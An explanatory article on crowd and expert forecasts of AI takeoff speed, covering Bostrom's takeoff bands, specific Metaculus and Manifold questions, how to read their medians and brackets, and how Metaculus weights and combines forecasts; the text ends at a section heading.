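# Crowd forecasts of AI takeoff speed and their error bars

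## What takeoff speed is and what a crowd forecast of it says

AI takeoff is AI's progress from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how fast that happens. Some writers describe takeoff by its effects instead. Daniel Kokotajlo, in a note for the research group AI Impacts, describes it as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so its speed can't be measured from past cases. Forecasting sites, betting markets and research institutes collect many people's guesses and merge them into single figures, each with a range around it.

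Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* sorts takeoffs by length. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Bostrom chose these bands by how much people could do in response. During a slow takeoff, governments could negotiate treaties, train experts and try one approach after another. During a moderate one, they could use existing institutions but would have little time to build new ones. In a fast takeoff, nearly everything would depend on preparations already made. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the same worry about questions such as the rights of digital beings and the division of resources in space, which societies would have to settle much faster than their institutions can normally work, with little room for trial and error.

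Takeoff speed is a separate question from when human-level AI will arrive. A person can believe that human-level AI is a century away and still expect superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) to follow within a week. Someone else can expect human-level AI next year, with long, gradual progress after it.

Bostrom's own reasoning about speed rests on a ratio:

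rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expects optimization power to rise once AI reaches human level, at first because success attracts money and people, and later because the AI does more of the work itself. Past a point he calls the crossover, the system does most of the work of improving itself, and each improvement speeds up the next unless recalcitrance rises to match. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one.

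*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, lays the argument out in ten steps, though its writer doubts that the argument holds. The step most open to dispute is the claim that heavy effort before the crossover will either produce explosive growth or bring the crossover close. One commenter on the guide points out that effort on all sorts of projects increases all the time without any project coming to rival the rest of the world as a source of its own inputs. The guide also mentions an objection from the writer Kevin Kelly that faster thinking would soon have to wait for slower processes. Bostrom suggests that a new human-level AI could leap ahead by reading the whole internet, and another commenter asks why it would not have done so on the way to human level. Language models have since confirmed that doubt, because they learn from a large share of the web's text from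 the start. This removes one source of sudden gains but does not refute the feedback argument. There is no agreed way to measure either term of the ratio, so any estimate in months has to come from people's judgement rather than from the argument alone.

### Where combined forecasts come from

Forecasting platforms ask people for probabilities directly. The best known is Metaculus, which merges its users' answers into one forecast and scores each user once the outcome is known. Metaculus states in its documentation that it is not a prediction market, though journalists and researchers often treat it as one.

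In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price is read as the event's probability. Manifold, a site where most trading uses play money, has hosted a market on takeoff speed. Traders bet on whether six months or fewer will pass between Manifold declaring that AGI (artificial general intelligence) has been achieved and declaring the same of superintelligence. The outcome depends on two polls, one for each milestone. The clock starts in the first month when more respondents say AGI exists than say it doesn't. If seven or more months then pass before the superintelligence poll gets a yes majority, the market resolves to No. The AGI poll doesn't define AGI, so traders are betting on the opinions of future poll respondents as much as on the technology.

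On expert panels, by contrast, the organisers choose who answers. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers in regular rounds. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a round about AI's effect on AI research itself, the mechanism that some experts expect to set off an explosion of capabilities. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a later round, in which the organisers also surveyed members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests).

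### Reading one forecast

At the end of 2021, the Metaculus user casens (2021) asked how many months would pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI (question 9062, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*). Weak AGI is the lower of the site's two thresholds for general AI, and a fixed list of tests defines it. In October 2026, Metaculus showed 357 forecasters and a combined answer of "28.1 months (8.45 - 117)".

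Each of those forecasters submitted a whole probability curve. According to Metaculus's beginners' guide, the user drags a bell curve along the range of possible answers, widens or narrows it, and can add more curves with different weights to put probability in several places. The site then combines everyone's curves into the "community prediction", giving recent forecasts more weight. The three published numbers are points on that combined curve.

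The first number, 28.1 months, is the median, so the crowd thinks the gap is equally likely to be shorter or longer than about two years and four months. The numbers in brackets are the 25th percentile, 8.45 months, and the 75th, 117 months (nine years and nine months). A quarter of the probability lies below 8.45 months and a quarter lies above 117 months, so the range between them contains the middle half.

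The range from 8.45 to 117 months covers only half of the crowd's probability. Error bars in scientific papers and opinion polls often cover 95%, so readers used to those may underestimate the chance of an outcome outside this range. If the crowd has judged its own uncertainty correctly, there is a one-in-four chance that superintelligence follows weak AGI in under eight and a half months, and a one-in-four chance that it takes nearly ten years or more.

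The bracket is also lopsided, extending about 20 months below the median and 89 months above it, so a single "plus or minus" figure can't describe it. Ratios work better. The lower end is the median divided by 3.3 and the upper end is the median multiplied by 4.2, which makes the upper end about 14 times the lower. A larger crowd does not shrink the bracket the way a larger sample shrinks a poll's margin of error. In November 2024, when casens's question had 283 forecasters, the upper end was about 12 times the lower.

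Tail probability is the probability forecasters give to extreme outcomes beyond the bracket. The Metaculus question's scale ran from 0.033 months (one day) to 600 months (fifty years), and forecasters could also put probability outside either end. In July 2025, the median was 29.9 months and the bracket ran from 8.15 to 120 months. Metaculus showed 1.2% of the probability below one day and 12.1% above fifty years, so even an 80% range, which cuts off a tenth of the probability at each end, would have run beyond fifty years.

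A tail that heavy has a large effect on any average. Suppose every outcome in the July 2025 forecast takes the lowest value that its part of the curve allows: zero for the quickest quarter, 8.15 months for the next, and so on up to 600 months for everything beyond the limit. The average is still about 98 months, more than three times the median. Such an average may not be trustworthy. *Metaculus and medians*, an essay about a forecast of infection numbers, contains a similar calculation in which the top 5% of the curve supplies nearly two-thirds of the expected value. The essay suggests that forecasters shaped the middle of their curves with care but paid very little attention to the tails.

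The forecast maps only roughly onto Bostrom's bands, because weak AGI is probably a lower starting point than the human level he had in mind. If a slow takeoff means ten years or more, its probability is a little under a quarter on the October 2026 curve. The probability of a fast takeoff is perhaps a few percent, based on the July 2025 tail. That leaves around 70% or more for a moderate takeoff, a band that includes gaps as different as two months and nine years.

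The forecast also does not give a date for superintelligence. Adding its median of 28.1 months to the Metaculus median for weak AGI, which was 3 September 2027 as of October 2026, gives January 2030. That is not necessarily the median date for superintelligence, because the medians of two skewed distributions do not generally add up to the median of their sum, and the gap may depend on when weak AGI arrives.

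### Three meanings of "error bar"

People in this field use "error bar" to mean at least three things, and the Metaculus bracket doesn't exactly match any of them.

A crowd forecast can have a wide range because each forecaster is uncertain and submits a wide curve, or because forecasters disagree and their curves are far apart. The combined range may not show which. If half a crowd is almost certain that the gap will be eight months and the other half is almost certain that it will be ten years, averaging their probabilities gives a middle-half range of roughly eight months to ten years, close to the real forecast's range. A crowd whose members all submitted the same broad curve could produce that range too. In the divided crowd, though, hardly anyone believes in the median, and it would be worth finding out what each camp knows.

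In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute roughly half of the variation in expert forecasts to uncertainty within individuals and half to disagreement between them. This split is for all the panel's questions together, and it could be different for questions about takeoff.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) separates uncertainty from disagreement when he reports a survey of AI researchers about the automation of all human work. In his combined curve, the median expert gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, which expresses uncertainty. He shows disagreement by adding the range of the middle half of the experts, whose probabilities for 2048 ran from 1% to 60%. The combined curve alone doesn't show that a quarter of the respondents thought full automation by 2048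 was practically impossible.

Experts have disagreed about takeoff just as widely. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025, first released in 2014) reports a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked how likely superintelligence would be within two years, and within thirty, of machines that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. The median answers were 10% and 75%. Answers to the thirty-year question had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, and group medians ranged from 50% among highly cited AI researchers to 90% among people from a conference on general AI. The Metaculus crowd of 2026 puts a little under half its probability on two years or less, but it counts from what looks like an easier milestone. Opinion may have changed a lot between the survey and the Metaculus forecast, but they also drew on different people and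 defined superintelligence differently.

The remaining meaning is that the whole method may be unreliable. Forecasters could all be candid about their uncertainty and agree with each other, and still be wrong because they share a mistake. Metaculus says crowds do well because individual biases tend to balance out, provided the whole group is not biased in the same way. The normal check is to compare many past forecasts with what happened. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that the field has no resolved forecasts against which to test its probabilities for general AI. Language models largely drafted this RAND report, and human researchers checked and revised it. Question 9062 will not resolve soon, because Metaculus accepts forecasts on it until 2150 and has scheduled its resolution for 1 January 2200.

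## How questions about takeoff speed are defined

A forecasting question about takeoff speed needs a starting event, an ending event, and someone to decide when each has happened. Gap questions ask how much time passes between two AI milestones, while growth questions ask how fast world output rises. The same view of the future can imply a fast takeoff on a gap question and a slow one on a growth question, so forecasts are hard to interpret without the definitions used.

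### Gap questions

Question 9062, which had the median of 28.1 months, measures the time from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI. An older Metaculus question, number 4123, has the same start but ends at the first "superintelligent oracle". Bostrom uses "oracle" for an AI that only answers questions, so a system could presumably qualify without being able to run a company or control a robot. An oracle should therefore be easier to achieve, and the forecasts are consistent with this. Metaculus showed a median of 19.1 months for 4123 when 233 people had answered it, compared with 29.9 months for 9062 in July 2025. However, different people answered the two questions, so the difference is not a reliable measure of how much easier an oracle would be.

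The scales for 4123 and 9062 both start at one day, but the first ends at 360 months (thirty years) and the second at fifty years. Someone who expects a gap of forty years can therefore mark it on 9062 but not on 4123, where 14.6% of the crowd's probability lay beyond the upper limit. Neither scale allows negative numbers, so a forecaster who thinks superintelligence might arrive before anyone certifies weak AGI can only put that probability below one day, together with the probability of an almost instant takeoff.

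Some gap questions add a condition about effects. Manifold's *When will a fast takeoff scenario* counts a takeoff as fast only if, within six months of the first AGI, superintelligence arrives and causes significant, disruptive social, political or environmental change. A superintelligence that arrived soon after AGI but stayed inside a laboratory for its first six months would fail this test, yet still produce a very short answer to question 9062.

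### Whether the clock has already started

Metaculus's test for weak AGI, which it calls "weakly general" AI, is a list of four tasks:

- Pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell the machine from a person) of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest.
- Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which the system has to work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.
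- Match the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages.
- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, with less than the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

A single system has to do all four and be integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or name the objects in the game. Some copies of the list also require that the training data include fewer than ten SAT exams, which developers who train on much of the web would have trouble showing.

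Critics object that a system could do most of these tasks without being good at anything else. At least one forecaster thinks the list would fall far short of AGI without the Atari game. It is the only item that requires the system to learn something new.

Most of the benchmarks on the list have arguably been met. According to the aggregator Blockchain News, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick claimed in February 2026 that models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4 had met every benchmark except the Atari game. Mathematical ability is no longer an obstacle. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that multiple AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a far harder exam than the SAT.

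The Turing test is more doubtful than Mollick's claim suggests. Metaculus's administrators interpret it as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because past Loebner judges asked the chatbots Winograd-style questions. Someone has to organise such a test, and there is little incentive to do so. One trader in Manifold's *AGI When* market sold their shares for this reason, and commented that developers now constrain leading models so that they don't appear human, which could delay a result until years after the ability exists.

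Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge in* (2021) is a related question about the Atari game, with a much stricter limit of 30 minutes. It was still open in November 2025, with an estimate of April 2026, so it does not settle the 100-hour version.

Metaculus still had its weak AGI question open in October 2026, yet the crowd placed a quarter of its probability on dates up to 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some of this is probably from old forecasts that nobody had revised. The rest makes sense only if some forecasters think that a qualifying system already exists and that Metaculus will later recognise it and backdate the milestone. If the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence were counted from Mollick's claim in mid-February, it would already have lasted nearly eight months by early October, almost as long as the lower quartile of the 9062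 forecast.

It is harder to argue that a system has met Metaculus's higher threshold, "general" AI. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly* copies the criteria so that traders can bet on them. One unified system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes images and audio. It must score at least 75% on every subject and 90% on average in a large question-and-answer dataset, and solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer. Progress in language models alone does little to meet the last requirement, the ability to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions.

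However, the question can resolve without a public demonstration. A confident and credible statement from the developers is enough, as is a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. The question resolves on whichever comes first. Some traders doubt that even this list is demanding enough. A small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, stood at 76%, but its author will resolve it based on whether he feels comfortable calling the system AGI.

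A reader quoted in *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice* noticed that the Metaculus crowd expected superintelligence about ten months after the first AGI but general AI eleven years after weak AGI. The reply calls this an inconsistency that others had already pointed out. A smaller inconsistency remained in October 2026. The weak AGI and gap forecasts together implied superintelligence around January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI, November 2030.

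About 1,900 people had answered the general AI question, far more than had answered the gap question, so the two forecasts partly reflect different crowds. The forecasts may also be compatible, because an AI could beat the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks while robots still had trouble handling small car parts.

### Growth questions

Takeoff speed can be defined by economic growth instead of a list of tasks. AI Impacts presents Bostrom's bands alongside a test proposed by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Under this test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. The four years have to be over first because any four-year interval containing a one-year doubling would otherwise count too.

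The annual growth needed to double output in *n* years is

2^(1/n) − 1

which comes to about 9% for eight years, 19% for four, 41% for two and 100% for one. World output has lately grown by about 3% a year, a rate at which it takes some 23 years to double. Christiano's slow takeoff therefore includes growth about six times as fast as today's. He means slow in comparison with a sudden jump, and anyone living through it would find it extremely fast.

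AI Impacts also looked for precedents, meaning times when output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. The cases it found happened thousands of years ago, one of them most likely between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC. Even the Industrial Revolution was gradual by this standard. This is some evidence for a slow takeoff, although estimates of prehistoric output are very rough and there are only a few such transitions.

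Metaculus turned the test into question 736, *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018), and forecasters gave it a 57% probability in October 2025. Question 10574, *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), keeps the four-to-one ratio but applies it to slower growth. Its forecast was 61%, from only 45 forecasters.

The 57% on question 736 may not be the overall probability of a slow takeoff, because it is hard to reconcile with a related forecast. *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (WilliamKiely, 2020) asked only whether a four-year doubling will happen before 2050, and the crowd answered 43%. A Yes on question 736 also requires a four-year doubling. If one crowd held both views, at least 14 of the 57 percentage points would have to come from doublings after 2050, yet Metaculus has scheduled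 736 to resolve on 1 January 2050. The two crowds may disagree. Or many people may have read 736 as assuming explosive growth and asking only about the order of events, in which case 57% is a conditional probability and the overall chance of a slow takeoff is lower.

Metaculus' question 7018, *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed, will the world* (2021), combines the two approaches. Forecasters estimate the time between AGI and the first year in which world output is 25% higher than in every previous year. Comparing with every previous year rules out a mere recovery, since a 25% rise after output fell by a fifth would only return it to its earlier level. Answers can range from fifty years before AGI to fifty years after it.

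In October 2025 the median forecast put explosive growth 3.36 years after AGI, but the 25th percentile put it 1.59 years before. So the crowd gave more than a one-in-four chance that explosive growth comes first. Forecasters who expect that presumably think narrower AI systems can transform the economy without any one of them meeting the definition of AGI.

Other growth forecasts are hard to reconcile with this one. Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow by at* (2020) sets a threshold of 30% growth in any of the fifteen years after human-level AI, and the crowd put the chance of reaching it at 58%. But in October 2026, the Metaculus median for average annual world growth five years after AGI was 7.41%. At that rate output takes nearly ten years to double, longer than even the eight-year interval in question 10574. Only 35 people had given a forecast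 for growth after AGI, so the mismatch may reflect which forecasters answered. A forecaster who accepted both 7.41% and the median of question 7018 would have to expect a short burst of growth that largely faded within a couple of years.

| Metaculus question | What it measures | Possible answers | Forecasts close | Scheduled resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9062 | Time from weak AGI to superintelligent AI | 1 day to 600 months | 1 Jan 2150 | 1 Jan 2200 |
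| 4123 | Time from weak AGI to a superintelligent oracle | 1 day to 360 months | 1 Jan 2200 | 1 Jan 2300 |
| 736 | Four-year doubling of output before a one-year doubling | Yes or No | 1 Jan 2030 | 1 Jan 2050 |
| 10574 | Eight-year doubling of output before a two-year doubling | Yes or No | 31 Dec 2029 | 31 Dec 2049 |
| 7018 | Time from AGI to a 25% rise in output | 50 years before to 50 years after | 1 Jan 2050 | 1 Jan 2200 |

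Metaculus stops taking forecasts on questions 736 and 10574 around the start of 2030, about ten months before the crowd's median date for general AI. Unless Metaculus extends the deadline, the final forecasts may come from people who haven't yet seen general AI.

### The dispute over output

Christiano chose output because he expects very powerful AI to raise it, whatever else such AI does, and because he considers it a good indicator of other large effects, including military advantages. Statisticians also already measure output, so nobody has to decide whether a machine is intelligent. Christiano expects a slow takeoff because, before anyone builds an AI that can double the economy in a year, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one that is already valuable enough to speed up growth a great deal.

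Kokotajlo thinks output is the wrong measure. He cares most about the point after which people can no longer change how AI turns out, and he argues that this point could come before growth accelerates. Output measures what people buy and sell, so a laboratory that kept its best system for its own research, or a government that used one for hacking, could gain a decisive lead while growth barely changed. On this view, question 736 could resolve long after the outcome people were worried about, or resolve as a slow takeoff even though the takeoff was over before the first doubling.

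The measure can also make a gradual takeoff look abrupt. Suppose AI improves steadily over fifteen years, but most production still needs people for a few steps. Those steps limit output, which grows only modestly for most of the period. Then AI learns to do the last of them, and output doubles in a year with no four-year doubling before it. Question 736 would resolve to No, the fast answer, even though progress had been visible and fairly even for fifteen years. I think Christiano would have to reply that partial automation is already worth a lot, which is plausible for many industries but depends on how easily firms can reorganise around the missing steps.

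Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, expects a sudden takeoff. By another writer's account, he thinks the chance of Christiano's sequence is far below 30% because so many things have to go right. Output has to double within a single year at some point. AI good enough to double output over four years has to arrive before the world ends, and it must not lead to superintelligence in less than four years. If a sudden catastrophe comes first, there may be no doubling of any length to observe.

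This makes the forecast on question 736 hard to interpret. A low probability could come from someone who expects growth to leap from 3% to 100%, or from someone who expects no growth because everyone is dead. A yes-or-no question about output can't distinguish between these views.

### Questions that nobody can settle

Metaculus resolves a question as "ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the question's wording or assumptions have failed. In both cases the forecasts earn no score. In March 2025, Metaculus resolved *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) as ambiguous, probably because the contest had stopped running. The median forecast at the time was July 2031. The criteria for weak AGI remain usable because they require only a test of the same type, but somebody must now judge which tests qualify.

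Questions that depend on a Turing test can be hard to resolve even when they don't rely on a defunct contest. Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* had 791 forecasters. In December 2024, it was closed to forecasts but had not been resolved.

Milestones can also arrive in the reverse of the expected order. Question 7018 allows for this by including negative years. The scale of Question 9062 does not allow for it, although the order could easily be reversed there, since a superintelligent system might exist before anyone tests it on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

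Metaculus uses a resolution council for questions that no written rule can settle. The council is a person or group that decides the outcome by judgement. By default, Metaculus appoints one individual, who may not forecast on the question. *Long list of AI questions* contains many questions written for a council to resolve, on the grounds that a council willing to put in the effort could resolve topics that have no clear source of data. A council lets question writers ask about what they care about, such as superintelligence, rather than a proxy such as assembling a model car. But forecasters then have to guess how a stranger will interpret the word, possibly decades from now.

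Manifold's market *Will six months or fewer elapse between when Manifold declares the achievement* lets users decide, by majority vote in polls, when weak AGI and superintelligence have been achieved. Its creator complains that other markets depend on arbitrary criteria chosen by one person. The polls' only guidance is that neither AGI nor superintelligence needs to be able to manipulate the physical world. When the market opened, a third of respondents already believed that weak AGI existed, and the creator projected a majority by February 2025. The market also resolves to Yes if the superintelligence poll reaches a majority first.

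Monthly polls at least guarantee an answer as long as Manifold keeps running them. But opinion about AGI could shift because of a popular product or a change in how people use the term. The published rules also don't stop traders from voting in the polls that decide their bets.

No resolution procedure works if nobody is left to carry it out. Metaculus has a question on whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI, and in October 2026 the crowd's answer was 1%. A forecaster who answered 99% and was right would never receive the points. Forecasters who care about their scores therefore have an incentive to answer as if people will survive, on this question and on every question in the table. The distortion is probably small for forecasters who think extinction unlikely, but it could account for most of the answer from those who share Yudkowsky's view.

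### One imagined takeoff

Suppose a system completes the weak AGI list in January 2028, and five months later the same company has an AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Question 9062 resolves at five months, well within the fastest quarter of the crowd's forecast. The company keeps the new system under tight restrictions, and the power stations, factories and robots needed to use it widely take years to build. World output grows by 10% in 2030, 16% in 2031, 20% in 2032, 24% in 2033 and 30% in 2034, and doesn't double within a single year until 2037.

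By the end of 2034, output is about 2.2 times what it was four years earlier. The four-year doubling has come first, so question 736 resolves Yes and the takeoff counts as slow. If AGI is dated to 2028 for question 7018, the answer is about six years, because growth of 24% in 2033 just misses the threshold.

Suppose a majority of respondents to a Manifold poll agree in February 2028 that AGI exists, although access is restricted and few of them can use it. If the superintelligence poll doesn't reach a majority until January 2029, eleven months later, the market on fast takeoff would resolve to No. The takeoff wouldn't qualify as fast under the market that also requires disruptive change within six months, either.

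If nobody had tested the first system on the Atari game until May, the answer to question 9062 would have been one month instead of five, even though the AI's abilities would have been the same.

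## How Metaculus combines individual forecasts

Metaculus averaged 357 forecasts, giving recent ones far more weight than old ones, to produce "28.1 months (8.45 - 117)". The published numbers therefore depend on the averaging rule as well as on what forecasters believe, and another standard rule could give a much narrower range from the same forecasts.

### From sliders to a curve

On Metaculus, people forecast a numeric question, such as question 9062, by dragging bell curves along its scale. Each curve is a logistic distribution, which has slightly heavier tails than a normal distribution, and each person can combine up to five of them.

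Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that AI will quickly take over its own development, in which case she expects superintelligence about six months after weak AGI. Otherwise she expects it to take about fifteen years. She can put one curve around 6 months with a weight of 70% and another around 180 months with a weight of 30%. Her forecast is then

F(x) = 0.7 F₁(x) + 0.3 F₂(x)

where F(x) is the probability that the gap is at most x months. A distribution made by averaging probabilities like this is called a mixture. A single bell curve would have had its peak somewhere between the two scenarios, at a gap she thinks is unlikely.

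According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, when a forecaster puts probability beyond either end of the scale, the site records only the total past each limit, not how she would spread it. The data therefore can't show whether the 12.1% that the crowd put above fifty years in July 2025 came from people who expect a gap of sixty years or a thousand. To prevent extreme scores, the site also spreads about 1% of the probability evenly across the whole scale, so no gap within the limits gets a probability of zero, even from a forecaster who considers it impossible.

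### How much each forecast counts

Metaculus keeps only the latest forecast from each person and numbers these forecasts from the oldest (1) to the newest (N). Forecast number n gets a weight proportional to e^√n. On a numeric question, the combined curve is the weighted average of everyone's curves:

F(x) = Σ e^√n Fₙ(x) / Σ e^√n

The published median and bracket come from this F(x). The crowd's curve is a mixture of individual forecasters' curves, just as each forecaster's curve is a mixture of curves for different scenarios.

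Metaculus gives newer forecasts much more weight than older ones. With 357 forecasts, the newest gets 2.8% of the total weight, about ten times its equal share. The newest 24 together get about half, and the newest 100 get 95%. The oldest 178, half of the crowd, together get less than 0.3%.

A common way to describe such a set of weights is the effective number of forecasts,

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

which is the number of equally weighted forecasts that would be equally exposed to chance. For 357 forecasters it is about 70. It grows roughly with the square root of the crowd, so the 1,900 or so people who answered the general AI question count as about 170.

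With an effective number of 70, the median is less certain than the headcount suggests. If the forecasts were independent, chance differences in who answered would give the combined probability at any point a standard error of at most about six percentage points. The error would be that large only if every forecaster were certain. On a curve this wide, a six-point shift near the middle would move the median from 28 months to about 21 or 38. If all 357 forecasts counted equally, the equivalent range would be about 25 to 32 months.

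The forecaster with two scenarios starts with 2.8% of the weight because her forecast is the newest. If she puts 20 points more probability than the crowd on gaps under 28 months, she raises the crowd's figure by about half a point. Her weight falls to 1.4% after another 24 people have joined and to 0.2% after 100. Weight depends on the order of forecasts, not their age, so if nobody else forecasts for five years, she keeps her full weight throughout.

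She can prevent the decline by "reaffirming" her forecast, which records the same curve with a new date and presumably makes it the newest. She can also withdraw it, after which it stops counting, but the crowd's past forecasts don't change.

Metaculus also withdraws forecasts automatically unless forecasters update or reaffirm them. It announced important updates to this feature in June 2025. By default, a forecast expires after 10% of the question's lifetime, which is about five weeks for a year-long question. Question 9062 stays open until 2150, so its default is nearly thirteen years, and a forecast from the opening day would expire in late 2034. Recency weights therefore provide almost all of the protection against stale forecasts on this question.

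Metaculus excludes bot forecasts from the community prediction by default, so the prediction on takeoff comes from people, though some may consult language models before forecasting.

### Whether recent forecasts deserve the weight

Recent forecasts can take account of new evidence, and a forecast about AI from 2022 predates most of what is now known about how language models improve. There is some evidence that giving recent forecasts more weight helps. On about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, recency-weighted forecasts beat unweighted ones, and the choice of weights mattered more than the averaging rule. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* compares the recency-weighted crowd with small groups of its most accomplished members, which almost always did worse. One commenter asked how much of the crowd's advantage came from the recency weights, since a few people can't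 update as often as hundreds can.

But recent forecasts aren't always better informed. If an article about takeoff sends two dozen readers to question 9062, their first guesses will make up nearly half of the combined forecast, and forecasts from people who have studied the subject for years will count for less unless those people reaffirm them. The effect is worst when the crowd is divided, because small changes in weight can move the median a long way.

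*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* tests whether past movements in the community prediction help to predict later ones, which they shouldn't if the prediction already reflects the available information. On questions with few predictions, movements tended to reverse, probably because single forecasts added noise. On the largest questions, movements had a slight tendency to continue, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1, so those forecasts may be a little slow to update. Question 9062 has more forecasters than at least 90% of the 850 resolved questions, so its forecast is more likely to be slow than noisy. But the correlation is small, and the test covers movements over days more than the slow changes of opinion that matter on a question like this.

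Hassoun, Powell and MacKay (2024), in *Kairosis*, propose weighting forecasts according to whether opinion has changed. For each moment while a question is open, their method estimates the probability that forecasts before and after it come from different distributions. It then takes a weighted median, giving the most weight to forecasts made since the last probable shift. If there has been no shift, old forecasts keep their influence. Hassoun and colleagues report that the method beats standard ones and performs well across different kinds of questions, although they developed it with geopolitical tournaments in mind.

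This approach would probably treat question 9062 very differently. The number of forecasters rose from 320 in July 2025 to 357 in October 2026, so at least 37 people forecast for the first time in those fifteen months. Forecasts from that period must carry at least about two-thirds of the weight, yet the median moved by less than two months and the bracket hardly changed. With so little sign of a shift, there is little reason to give the older forecasts almost no weight.

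The stability may also mean that the newcomers weren't independent. Metaculus hides the community prediction when a question first opens, so that the earliest answers don't anchor later ones. On question 9062 the prediction seems to have become visible after a day. By default, the site takes a "spot score" when it reveals the community prediction, and this question's spot score dates from 31 December 2021. Nearly everyone since then could see the crowd's answer before giving their own. Someone with no strong view about takeoff might reasonably start from the crowd's curve and adjust it a little. If so, the bracket is stable partly because people copied it.

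### Averaging probabilities or averaging quantiles

Suppose two hypothetical forecasters have equal weight. Forecaster A expects a gap of about 6 months, with the middle half of the probability between 3 and 12 months. Forecaster B expects 96 months, with the middle half between 48 and 192. Both distributions are lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the gap is normally distributed.

Metaculus would average the probabilities from forecasters A and B. A gives a 91% chance that superintelligence has arrived by 24 months and B gives 9%, so the combined forecast gives 50%, and its median is 24 months. The combined forecast's 25th percentile is about 6 months, because A puts half of its probability before that point and B puts almost none there.

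Quantile averaging instead averages the two forecasters' values at each percentile. Their 25th percentiles are 3 and 48 months, which average to √(3 × 48) = 12 months on a logarithmic scale, so the new 25th percentile is 12 months. The median is again 24 months, but the 75th percentile is 48 months.

| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Chance of under 6 months | Chance of over 10 years |
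|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 3 | 6 | 12 | 50% | 0.2% |
| Forecaster B | 48 | 96 | 192 | 0.3% | 41% |
| Mixture | about 6 | 24 | about 96 | 25% | 21% |
| Quantile averaging, log months | 12 | 24 | 48 | 9% | 6% |
| Quantile averaging, plain months | 25.5 | 51 | 102 | 2% | 20% |

The upper end of the mixture's bracket is 16 times the lower end. With quantile averaging on log months, it is 4 times the lower end, the same ratio as for A and B individually. Quantile averaging places the combined curve between the two forecasts without making it wider, so the width of the bracket doesn't reflect how much A and B disagree. For a government that wants to know the chance of having under six months to react, the mixture gives 25% and quantile averaging gives 9%.

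Another drawback of quantile averaging is that its result depends on the scale. In the last row, averaging months instead of their logarithms more than doubles the median. A mixture avoids this because the probability of a gap under 24 months is the same on any scale.

However, the mixture is more sensitive to weights. If B's share rises from 50% to 60%, the mixture's median rises from 24 to 39 months, while the median from quantile averaging on log months rises only to 32. Neither forecaster puts much probability near 24 months, so the mixture's median has to move a long way to cover another few percent of probability. A burst of new forecasts on one side of a divided crowd could therefore shift the mixture's median substantially.

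The right rule depends on why A and B disagree. Suppose A believes that AI can speed up its own development without limit, and B believes that chip shortages and slow experiments will prevent this. If one of them is right, the gap will probably be near 6 months or near 96, and a forecast concentrated around 24 months would describe neither possibility well. By the laws of probability, the combined forecast should then be a mixture of the two, each weighted by the chance that its theory is true. But if A and B share a theory and have made noisy estimates of the same quantity, their errors should partly cancel, and a curve between their forecasts makes more sense.

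Disagreement about takeoff looks more like a conflict between theories, which favours Metaculus's choice of a mixture. But it also makes the recency weights look strange, because each weight in a mixture of theories should be the probability that the theory is true, and when someone last updated their forecast is a poor guide to that.

Mixtures also have a statistical drawback. If each forecaster is well calibrated (their stated probabilities match how often things happen) and their curves differ, averaging the probabilities gives a curve that is too wide. Lichtendahl and colleagues compared the two rules in 2013 and found that averaging quantiles gives a sharper forecast that may also be better calibrated. But if forecasters are overconfident, the mixture's extra width helps correct for that.

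Later empirical work suggests that quantile averaging can do better in the tails of the curve and mixtures in the centre. Some statisticians have proposed rules that fall between the two. These findings weakly support using a mixture to find the middle half, and they are a reason to trust its tail probabilities less. None of them comes from takeoff questions.

### Combining yes-or-no forecasts

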